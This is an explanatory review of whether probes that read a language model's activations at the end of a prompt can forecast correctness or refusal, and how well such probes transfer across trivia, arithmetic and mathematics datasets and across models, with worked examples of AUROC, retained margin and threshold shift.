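# Do pre-generation predictors of language model behavior transfer across tasks and models?

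## What is a pre-generation predictor, and what counts as transfer?

A pre-generation predictor is a small classifier that forecasts what a large language model will do with a prompt before the model starts its answer. It takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs a score for an outcome such as a correct answer or a refusal. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version in 2022, and researchers have since built many more on openly available models. The forecast takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the prompt and a short calculation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a predictor to send each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to a model likely to solve it. They matched the accuracy of their best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

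Most practical uses depend on transfer. Someone who trains a predictor on trivia questions will want to use it on other questions, whose answers nobody has checked yet. Transfer results also help show whether models carry one general signal of coming failure or a different one for each kind of task.

### The prompt-final state

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and the ones before it. The vector at a given position and layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Geometry of Confabulation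 and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies small models including Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

The prompt-final state is the activation vector at the last prompt token, before the model generates any output. Kazei gives three reasons for reading the model there. First, each position draws only on earlier ones, so only the last position can reflect the whole prompt. Second, at the top layer, the state is one linear step from the scores of the first answer token. Third, the state contains nothing the model has written. Once an answer begins, each generated token becomes new input, and a probe (a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations) may pick up the answer's wording instead of what preceded it. Results from post-answer probes, which read the state after some or all of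 the answer exists, are therefore only indirect evidence about pre-generation prediction.

Studies differ slightly in what they treat as the end of the prompt. Chat models wrap a user's message in a template, whose closing tokens end the user's turn and open the assistant's. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched those closing tokens for the position that worked best. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) always uses the last token of the templated prompt, while *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the question. All these positions come before the first output token.

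### Building a predictor

To build a probe, a researcher runs a set of questions with known answers through the model. For each question, they save the prompt-final state (usually at many layers), let the model answer, and label the answer. They then fit a probe that maps the saved states to the labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this with 60,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They turned off random sampling, so the model had one fixed answer to each question, and labeled that answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Collecting the states took nearly all the computing time, and fitting the probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. About 160 labeled questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set.

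The choice of label determines what the probe forecasts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, so their probe partly forecasts knowledge refusals, in which a model declines because it lacks the answer. Kazei labeled refusals and confabulations (fluent, confident wrong answers) separately, so he could train one probe for correctness and another to distinguish refusals from confabulations. Of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kamiński and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, which mark each question as answerable or not, and fitted their probes without generating any answers. Such a probe detects a property of the question, so it forecasts behavior only to the extent that the model's behavior follows that property. Models often answer unanswerable questions, which limits the forecast.

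### Two ways to fit the probe

The simpler fit uses the difference between class means. Let h be a prompt-final state at the chosen layer. Average the states that preceded correct answers to get μ₁, and those that preceded wrong answers to get μ₀. The direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, the midpoint is μ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2, and the score of a new state is

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

The score measures how far the state lies from the midpoint along the line joining the two averages. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with μ₁ = (4, 3) and μ₀ = (1, −1). Then w = (3, 4), its length |w| is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A state h = (3.5, 3) differs from the midpoint by (1, 2), so its score is (1×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.2, which puts it on the "correct" side. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose this fit to test whether correctness lies along a single line in activation space.

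Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best explain the labels. It models the probability of a correct answer as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b to minimize the sum over training examples of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the 0-or-1 label, plus a penalty λ|w|² that discourages large weights. The penalty is needed because a state has thousands of numbers and a training set may have only hundreds of examples. Kamiński and colleagues set its strength by cross-validation (repeated fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest) and first rescaled every coordinate by its average and spread in the training data. Kazei also compressed each state to 16 numbers before fitting.

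The class-mean difference and logistic regression each yield one direction, but the two directions can differ considerably. The class-mean difference doesn't account for how widely the states scatter, whereas logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which both classes vary a lot. When Kazei compared them on refusals and confabulations in Qwen3-1.7B, they were 63° apart, and the class-mean difference had also captured topic and recency. A direction that partly encodes topic is unlikely to work well on a new topic.

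### AUROC

Most studies grade a probe by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Here are five invented questions with their scores; the last column is used later.

| Question | Model's answer | Score | Score after a shift of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | wrong | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| C | correct | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| D | correct | 0.3 | −2.7 |
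| E | wrong | −0.9 | −3.9 |

Three correct answers (A, C and D) and two wrong ones (B and E) make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A scores above both B and E, while C and D score above E but below B. The probe scores the correct answer higher in four of the six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score wrong answers above correct ones. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not increase when a probe always predicts the more common outcome. If a model fails 85% of the questions on a test, a predictor that always forecasts failure has 85% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

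### Frozen transfer and the retained margin

Frozen transfer means applying a trained probe to new data or a new model without refitting any part of it, including the direction, the midpoint and any rescaling. Recomputing the averages on the new data, even without using its labels, is not frozen transfer.

A transferred score needs something to compare it with, since some tasks are hard to forecast for any probe. The usual comparison is a native probe, trained on the same dataset and model as the test. The retained margin expresses one as a share of the other:

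retained margin = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

A probe with a native AUROC of 0.80 and a transferred AUROC of 0.65 keeps half of its margin over chance (0.15/0.30). This ratio separates cases that subtraction treats as equal. Falls from 0.98 to 0.83 and from 0.65 to 0.50 are both drops of 0.15, but the first probe keeps 69% of its margin and the second keeps none. The ratio becomes meaningless when the native probe barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. A transferred probe can also outscore the native one. In Kazei's tests on Llama 3.2 3B, a probe from another question set reached 94.0% accuracy on his own set, against 93.5% for the native probe, perhaps because the other set was more varied.

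A transfer matrix shows the score for every pairing of training and test dataset, with native probes on the diagonal. It need not be symmetric. Kamiński and colleagues built matrices for six models. In the matrix for Qwen3.6-27B, a probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.88 on MuSiQue, while a probe trained on MuSiQue scored 0.77 on SQuAD 2.0. Both datasets pair questions with passages that may not contain the answer. A single off-diagonal score can therefore mislead readers about how much signal two datasets share.

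Some studies use other metrics. Kazei measures retention by accuracy above the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. By that measure, correctness probes kept 81% of their margin on Llama 3.2 3B, −14% on Qwen3-1.7B and −54% on Gemma 2 2B. A negative figure means the transferred probes did worse on average than the baseline. However, accuracy depends on the probe's threshold for predicting success, and a badly placed threshold can produce figures like these even when the probe ranks inputs well by their chance of success.

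### How a shift breaks a threshold

Suppose the states in a new dataset all differ from the old ones by the same vector δ, perhaps because the questions are longer. Every score then changes by δ·w/|w|. The last column of the table shows a shift of −3. The order of the five questions is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.67. But a rule that forecasts success for any score above 0 now forecasts failure for all five questions, and is right on two of them instead of four.

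Real probes can rank answers well on a new task even when their old threshold fails there. On questions about which country a city belongs to, the trivia-trained direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ranked Ministral 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.840. With the threshold also carried over from trivia, its accuracy was 0.500, which is chance. A probe trained on the city questions, with its own threshold, reached 0.774. Kamiński and colleagues found the same problem in a gate that replaced the model's answer with a refusal whenever a probe trained on other kinds of question estimated a more than 50% chance that the question was unanswerable. On the two models they examined in detail, the gate fired on 94–99% of mathematics items and on none of the SQuAD items, although the probe's ranking within each dataset beat chance in 7 of 8 combinations of model and dataset. The gate's rate of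 correct behavior was 0.05 to 0.09 lower than with a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure.

A good transferred AUROC is therefore evidence only about ranking. Acting on the scores also requires a threshold, and choosing one usually takes some labeled examples from the new setting. Shifts in the scores also distort an AUROC computed over several pooled datasets, since each dataset's scores may have shifted by a different amount.

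### What can change between training and test

The mildest change is in topic, such as moving a probe from general trivia to birth years or Olympic medals. The direction trained on trivia still works after several such changes. A change in task type goes further, for example from recalling a fact to solving a multi-step arithmetic problem. The prompt format can also change while the task stays the same, as when a problem is given over several messages instead of one. Many published comparisons combine several of these changes. Moving from TriviaQA to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, changes the subject, the question length and the kind of work needed to answer, so a failure to transfer can't be attributed to any one of them.

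Decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, is a special case because changing it can change the label but not the prompt-final state. For example, a model may fail a question when it gives its single most likely answer but pass by majority vote over five samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for single answers and 0.76 for majority votes on mathematics with the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the share of problems solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They trained a new probe for each setting, so the lower AUROCs reflect a lower native ceiling, not a failure to transfer.

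A predictor can "work on other models" in two senses: the same procedure can be repeated on each model, or a probe trained on one model can be reused on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did the first, fitting a new direction for each of six models. Their success shows that the method is general, but leaves open whether one model's probe can serve another. Reusing a trained probe is much harder. If two models have vectors of different lengths, the probe's formula cannot be computed. Equal lengths do not help much, because separately trained models need not store the same information in the same coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in width and depth. Ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance, while probes on anchored representations, which describe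 a state by its angular distances to a fixed set of example prompts, transferred strongly. Some of the paper's tests used states 128 tokens into a solution, so its findings apply to probes generally, not only to those that read the prompt-final state.

### Two controls for reading a transfer result

A probe may succeed by picking up the wording of the question, which any classifier could do without access to the model. In Kazei's question set, a text-only baseline (a predictor that receives only the question's words) could distinguish questions about events after the model's training cutoff from questions about earlier events with 94–95% accuracy, mostly from the year in the question. The model was wrong far more often on the later events, so a probe that only detected dates would look like one that detected correctness.

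A baseline has to be tested on the same transfer as the probe. Kamiński and colleagues tested two collections that mix answerable questions with ones nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. A word-frequency classifier trained on either collection and tested on the other reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. Both collections took their answerable questions from factual quizzes and had the unanswerable ones written separately, so the label coincided with writing style. A probe's transfer between them would therefore be weak evidence of a shared internal signal. The same classifier scored only 0.24 on a mathematics set whose answerable and unanswerable versions differ by minimal edits, so a probe's success there would be much stronger evidence.

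The second control is to choose the layer without using the target's labels. A researcher who saves the state at dozens of layers and reports the one that does best on the target data has used those labels, even if the probe itself is frozen. For the trivia-trained direction in Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.499 on GSM8K at the layer they had chosen on trivia, and 0.625 at the layer that did best on GSM8K. Only the 0.499 describes a predictor that someone could have deployed without labeled GSM8K answers. Searching over layers can raise the score even when there is no signal to find. With shuffled labels, Kazei's best-layer probe still beat a text-only baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average.

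How the layer is chosen can reverse a conclusion. Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance that an average cross-dataset AUROC of 0.65 or less, or a drop of 0.20 or more from the within-dataset AUROC, would count against a shared signal. Four of six models met this criterion when one common layer was chosen using labels from all the datasets. All six met it when the layer was chosen for each training dataset using only that dataset.

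## Does a correctness predictor trained on trivia work on other factual questions?

Factual questions give a correctness predictor its best chance of transferring, because recalling a fact is much the same task whatever the topic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained a predictor on trivia and applied it to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It ranked answers by likely correctness better than chance for every model and topic, though only slightly better on medals for some models. Kazei ran a similar test on three smaller models, and only one model's predictors kept most of their accuracy.

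### From trivia to cities, birth years and medals

Moreno Cencerrado's group used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and built three test sets from public tables. Cities has 10,000 questions about which country a city is in, Notable People has 16,000 about birth years, and Medals has 9,000 about which country won a given event at a given Olympics. All three require free-form answers, because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would make the correctness labels noisier. Every prompt included three worked examples to keep the answers in the right format.

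The researchers read each model's hidden state at the last token of the question. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose one layer per model, testing every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Performance leveled off around the middle of each network, and the chosen layers ranged from 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then split the remaining trivia questions into five parts, computed the class-mean difference on four, and tested this direction on the fifth and on part of each other dataset. They repeated this for all five splits and averaged the results. They used no labels from the other datasets to choose the layer or compute the direction, so the scores measure transfer without retraining.

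The table gives two AUROCs in each cell: the trivia-trained direction's, then that of an "assessor", a text-only baseline also trained on TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 / 0.852 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.680 / 0.623 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 / 0.759 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.770 / 0.568 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 / 0.807 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.586 / 0.622 |
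| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 / 0.790 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.638 / 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 / 0.846 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.645 / 0.638 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 / 0.789 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.670 / 0.626 |

The direction scored 0.73 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.68 to 0.83 on Notable People, 0.73 to 0.88 on Cities and 0.59 to 0.77 on Medals. The standard deviation across the five splits was at most 0.022 on these datasets.

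For five of the six models, the direction trained on trivia did better on Cities than on trivia. Success on Cities is probably easier to predict, since applying a direction to a new dataset cannot improve it. Success on Medals seems harder to predict. Even probes trained on Medals itself reached accuracies of only 0.64 to 0.68 for five of the models. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.78 and also had by far the best transferred score. Some of the weakness on Medals therefore comes from the dataset rather than the transfer.

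Picking the best layer separately for Cities and Medals, instead of choosing it on trivia, would have raised AUROC by at most about 0.05. The threshold was a much bigger problem. With both the direction and the threshold carried over from trivia, accuracy fell below 0.55 in nine of the 18 combinations of model and new factual dataset, while native probes scored between 0.64 and 0.81. Only a few combinations avoided this problem, such as Llama 3.3 70B on Cities, where the transferred probe scored 0.797 and the native probe 0.808.

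Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a confidence axis. On Notable People, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Its low-scoring correct answers were about less famous people, such as the actor Jim Carter. "I don't know" answers, which counted as errors, had the lowest scores.

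These examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the direction measures how familiar the model is with the subject of the question. Familiarity would predict success on trivia, cities and birth years because a model is more likely to know facts about subjects that appeared often in its training data. It would be much less useful for questions that are hard because the answer has to be worked out. The same direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K's word problems, although it reached 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic.

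### Comparison with question text and stated confidence

The assessor is a logistic regression fitted to predict whether a given language model would answer a question correctly. Its input is a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents the question's meaning, produced by an OpenAI embedding model. On TriviaQA, the assessor scored about 0.05 higher than the direction for five of the six models.

The assessor beat the direction on TriviaQA but did worse in 17 of 18 cells on other datasets. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on Medals, where the assessor scored 0.622 and the direction 0.586. A more flexible text predictor, built from decision trees, did best on TriviaQA and transferred worst. It scored 0.83 to 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.50 to 0.62 on Notable People and Medals.

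Each model also stated, as a percentage, how confident it was that it could answer the question. Stated confidence never beat the direction on the four factual datasets, and several of its scores were almost exactly 0.5, which is what a model would get by giving the same percentage every time. On simple arithmetic, however, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913, against 0.835 for the direction.

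The paper's text and table disagree about how much the direction outperforms the better baseline. On Notable People, the text reports a lead of 0.10 to 0.22 AUROC, but the table shows only 0.06 to 0.12. On Cities, the table shows a lead of 0.07 to 0.22. On Medals, the text calls the direction the strongest method, but the table shows it ranging from 0.04 behind the better baseline to 0.11 ahead.

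Even with the smaller margins, the comparison shows that a model's own states are a better basis for transfer than an external embedding of the question. It is weaker evidence that the states contain self-knowledge. They may just encode the obscurity of a name better than the embedding does, and the fixed wording of the birth-year questions is absent from the trivia training data. Kazei's text baselines, fitted separately on each dataset, avoid the wording problem but provide less evidence about transfer.

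### How the training questions affect transfer

The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. The direction was trained on trivia samples of different sizes, with ten random draws at each size, and every version was tested on all the datasets. The small samples that were enough for trivia were also enough for most transfers to other datasets, and larger models needed fewer questions. GSM8K scores stayed near chance at every sample size, so more trivia would not have helped there.

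Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this efficiency as strong support for the idea that models represent correctness along a line. That inference seems too strong. A few examples are enough to estimate a class-mean difference whenever some property separates the classes well, and that property could as easily be familiarity as correctness.

To find out whether trivia was special, the researchers also trained a direction on each of the other datasets and tested every direction on every dataset. Each direction predicted correctness decently on its own dataset, though Medals was often the weakest. Transfer was much less consistent, and directions from narrow datasets such as Cities and Notable People only sometimes worked well elsewhere. Across the models, the trivia direction transferred best, except to GSM8K and Medals. The researchers suggest that the variety in trivia leaves fewer dataset-specific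 patterns for a probe to exploit.

Llama 3.3 70B transferred across the most dataset pairs, which the paper interprets as a sign that larger models represent correctness more consistently. But Llama 3.3 70B was the only model of that size, and its trivia-trained direction had the second-lowest score of the six on Notable People.

They also measured the angles between the directions. Most directions from the narrow datasets were close to perpendicular to one another. The main exceptions were Cities and Notable People, whose directions were also closer to the trivia direction. They conclude that some directions capture cues that happen to go with correctness in one dataset. On Medals, for instance, a model might do well on sports that one country dominates. A probe could then learn to recognize those sports, which would not help it predict correctness on questions about birth years.

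A small calculation shows how such a cue can make a probe look good on its own dataset and fail on another. Suppose that, on dataset A, the average state before a correct answer differs from the average state before a wrong one by the vector c + a. Here c is a component that both datasets share, and a is a cue peculiar to A. On dataset B, the difference is c + b. Let the three vectors be perpendicular to each other. A class-mean probe trained on A separates A's two averages by |c + a|. It separates B's by

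(c + b)·(c + a) / |c + a| = |c|² / |c + a|

because only the shared component contributes to the product. If c has length 1 and each cue has length 3, the separation is 3.16 on A and 0.32 on B. The probe has lost nine tenths of its signal, and the cosine between the two datasets' own directions is 0.1. If the cues have length 0.5 instead, the separation is 1.12 on A and 0.89 on B. With the same scatter in the states, the probe with the big cue wins on its own dataset and loses on the new one. Its native score rewards it for the cue.

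The angle between two directions doesn't by itself prove that they carry different information. In his work on refusals, Kazei found two directions 81° apart that both ranked refusals above wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.895. This can happen when the states vary along both directions together. The transfer scores are therefore better evidence than the angles.

### ConfabQA and the three smaller models

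Kazei designed ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, to test whether a probe detects correctness rather than just dates. It has 143 questions about well-known facts from before the models' training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about later events. Without the obscure questions, "before the cutoff" and "answered correctly" would be nearly the same label. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently gave the wrong name, though the answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in its training data. That model answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the later ones.

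The question set has flaws that affect the transfer results. Kazei generated the questions with Google's Gemini and did not systematically check the reference answers. An automated audit of 400 later-event questions flagged 22 with a wrong answer or false premise and 43 that were ambiguous. It also found 63 groups of near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score of a native probe and so understates how much of that performance a transferred probe retains. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers of all three models. When it graded its own answers, it agreed with a web-searching Gemini model in 87% of cases, but Kazei had no independent grader check the answers of Llama 3.2 3B.

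For the transfer test, he added 800 questions from TriviaQA and 800 from PopQA, which turns facts from the public database Wikidata into questions. He sampled PopQA evenly across five bands of popularity. For each model, he fitted a correctness probe to the prompt-final states of one dataset and applied it, with the same rescaling and compression, to the other two. This gives three native scores and six transferred ones per model. To save time, he tested only four layers per model, and he reports results from the one nearest the model's best layer on ConfabQA. Each margin is the probe's accuracy minus the majority-class baseline of the test set.

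| Model | Average native margin | Average transferred margin | Share kept | Transfers above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's probes did better than Qwen's on their own datasets but worse after transfer. This is consistent with Gemma's probes relying more on cues specific to each dataset, which is how Kazei interprets the result. Qwen's probes had only a small margin to begin with, and the three transfers that succeeded beat the baseline by only 1.7 to 7.7 points.

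However, two transfers into PopQA pull down Gemma's average. The probe trained on ConfabQA correctly forecast whether Gemma would succeed on 38.3% of PopQA questions, and the probe trained on TriviaQA did so on 46.8%, while always forecasting failure would have been right on 80.2%. Gemma's other four transfers beat the baseline by 8.3 points on average.

With 38.3% accuracy, the probe was wrong on about 62% of the PopQA questions. Gemma answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, so wrongly predicted failures can make up at most about 20 of those 62 percentage points. On at least about 42% of the questions, then, the probe predicted success and Gemma failed. Either a threshold too low for the new dataset or poor ranking could cause this, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them.

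In the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Ministral 8B's direction ranked the answers on Cities well, but its trivia threshold gave only chance accuracy. Kazei's negative figures for Gemma and Qwen therefore show that the complete predictors failed, but not that the directions did. Llama's 81% was harder to achieve because both the ranking and the threshold had to carry over.

### Why Llama's probes transferred

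Llama's good average depends heavily on the transfers into ConfabQA, which account for over half of its total margin. Probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA reached 94.0% and 93.8% there, against a majority baseline of 69.4%. But Llama answered 80.7% of ConfabQA's pre-cutoff questions correctly and only 0.2% of the later ones, so a question's date nearly determines whether Llama gets it right. A baseline that used simple features of the question's text, its subject area and its category reached 91.8%, compared with 94.3% for the native probe, so the margin over the majority baseline makes the probe look more informative than it is.

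A probe trained on older trivia is unlikely to have learned that recent dates go with failure, so it must be using something that Llama's states share on unfamiliar trivia and recent events. It may be detecting that Llama is about to refuse. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and 31.5% of the TriviaQA questions, and refusals made up about 92% of its failures on ConfabQA. Kazei's correctness label counts refusals as wrong, so a probe could score well on all three datasets largely by predicting refusals. Qwen refused fewer than 2% of the questions in PopQA and TriviaQA, so its probes had little chance to learn this signal from them.

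Kazei tested this explanation within each dataset by removing the refusals and refitting the probes. Llama kept about 83% of its margin over the text baselines, so its states do distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But because the probes were refitted on each dataset, the test doesn't show how much of the frozen probes' transfer came from refusals. Repeating the transfer with refusals removed from both the training and the test data would show this.

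Kazei attributes the difference between the models to post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. Llama 3's post-training included a factuality step in which the developers probed what the model knew, found questions that it confidently answered wrongly, and generated refusals for them. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Kazei suggests that learning when to refuse requires a model to distinguish internally between known and unknown facts, and that a probe can then detect this distinction on any factual dataset.

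Kazei supports this with a check on model size. Qwen3-4B is about 25% larger than Llama 3.2 3B, yet its native probe beat the strongest text baseline on PopQA by only 5.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the smaller Qwen model and 24.9 for Llama. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in native performance. Kazei did not run the transfer test on Qwen3-4B, so the check supports his explanation of portability only indirectly.

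Model families differ in pretraining data and many other choices as well as post-training, and Kazei acknowledges that his comparison cannot separate these factors. He proposes changing the post-training recipe within one family.

The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues partly support the family explanation. Their two Llama models had the best transferred scores on Medals but came fourth and fifth on Notable People, behind Qwen 2.5 7B, whose trivia direction ranked answers well on both Notable People and Cities. These results don't refute Kazei's account, because the two studies used different model generations, sizes and metrics, but they make it unlikely that Llama probes generally transfer and Qwen probes don't.

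The wording of the questions may explain some of the transfer. Kazei's appendix describes a suitable control, a word-frequency classifier fitted to the same splits as the probes. He reasons that if this classifier transferred better than the probe, the model's states would have added nothing transferable beyond the question's text. The paper gives no scores for the control, so Llama's 81% can't be compared with a text-only result.

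The nearest substitute for the missing control is his comparison of native probes with text baselines on balanced samples, which contain equal numbers of successes and failures. Llama's probes beat the text baselines by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, but by only 0.9 on ConfabQA, a gap that searching over layers can produce by chance. The control matters most for transfers between PopQA and TriviaQA, because both consist mainly of short questions about named people, places and works, and wording that predicts failure in one could plausibly do so in the other.

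## Does it carry over to mathematics, code and longer reasoning?

The trivia direction failed on word problems in all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, though it worked on plain arithmetic. The familiarity explanation predicts the failure, because a model has to work out the answers to word problems. Probes trained on mathematics do better, and some keep most of their margin when moved from one mathematics dataset to another.

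### From trivia to arithmetic and word problems

The trivia study included 6,000 arithmetic questions, such as 927 plus 855 or 531 times 955, and GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps. For both sets, the table gives the AUROC of the trivia direction, read at the last token of the question. For GSM8K, it also gives the AUROC of the text-only baseline trained on trivia.

| Model | Arithmetic, direction | GSM8K, direction | GSM8K, text only | GSM8K problems solved |
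|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.858 | 0.534 | 0.558 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.835 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.847 | 0.552 | 0.576 | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 10.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.844 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 14.8% |

For five of the six models, the direction did better on arithmetic than on trivia itself. On GSM8K, it stayed close to chance and did worse than the text-only baseline in four models.

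The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested ranks answers to questions like "531 times 955" about as well as answers to trivia. It fails on problems that require the model to read a story and chain several calculations together. That failure is narrower than a failure on arithmetic, so their scores don't fit their conclusion that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal checks of correctness.

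The arithmetic success may also be less impressive than it looks. Adding two small numbers is much easier than multiplying two three-digit ones, so a rule based only on the operation and the size of the numbers might predict well which problems the model gets right. The researchers didn't test such a rule. Their text-only baseline scored 0.34 to 0.53 on arithmetic, but it was trained only on trivia, so it had no chance to learn that multiplication is hard.

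The GSM8K prompt also complicates the result because its three examples give only a final number, which probably pushed the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B solved only 36% of the problems, while a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who let models write out their reasoning. The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K is therefore mostly a failure to predict whether a model can solve a word problem without written reasoning.

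### Is there a signal to find on GSM8K?

Native probes, trained on GSM8K itself, can show whether the trivia direction missed a signal in the states. A native class-mean direction reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, while the trivia direction with its trivia threshold scored 0.50. Llama 3.1 8B solved 13% of the problems, so a classifier that always gave the same forecast would score 13% or 87% on the raw data. The score of exactly 0.50 therefore suggests that the researchers weighted successes and failures equally. By that measure, the native probes beat chance by 15 to 17 percentage points, so the states do contain some signal.

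How much of it the trivia direction captures takes some estimating, because these native scores are accuracies. Suppose the scores of successes and failures both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

accuracy = Φ(d/2) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

An accuracy of 0.67 gives d ≈ 0.88 and an AUROC of about 0.73. By this rough conversion, the trivia direction kept none of the native margin in Llama 3.3 70B and a little under half in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other four models fell in between.

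Choosing the layer that worked best on GSM8K improved the trivia direction's scores only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.68. For Ministral 8B, that was layer 2 of 36. The model can have done little work on the problem by then, so its score of 0.637 probably reflects surface features such as length.

### Probes trained on mathematics

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes directly on mathematics and defined success in three ways, requiring a single fixed answer to be correct, the majority vote of five sampled answers to be correct, or at least one of five answers to be correct. With majority votes, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an AUROC of 0.845 on MATH and 0.784 on GSM8K. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.761 and 0.568, and one using only problem length scored 0.68 and 0.59. Wording alone therefore predicts difficulty fairly well on MATH but only slightly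 better than chance on GSM8K.

They credit their better GSM8K scores to supervised training, but the trivia study's class-mean direction, which they call unsupervised, also uses labels of right and wrong answers. The two studies differ more in their training questions and prompts, and either difference could explain the gap in scores.

A probe on mathematics might detect how hard a problem is for people or how hard it is for the model being probed. To compare the two, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which have difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. The ratings use item response theory, which assigns an ability θ to each student and a difficulty b to each question. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))), so a question is rated hard if even able students often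 miss it. They measured difficulty for the model by the share of its sampled answers that were correct.

The probes were scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Probes for human difficulty reached 0.83 to 0.87, while probes for the model's success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. A word-frequency classifier reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for success rate.

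Part of this gap comes from noise in the labels. Human ratings pool the answers of many students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate came from five samples per problem and so could take only six values. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because the two Qwen2.5-Math models had 50 samples per problem and still reached only 0.64.

A probe that detects how hard people find a problem could work on many mathematics datasets, because every problem has some level of human difficulty. It would become less useful as the model improved and began to solve problems that people find hard. On the AMC problems, the probes' predictions of success forecast GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning effort, so the probes were not simply detecting human difficulty.

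### Transfer between mathematics datasets

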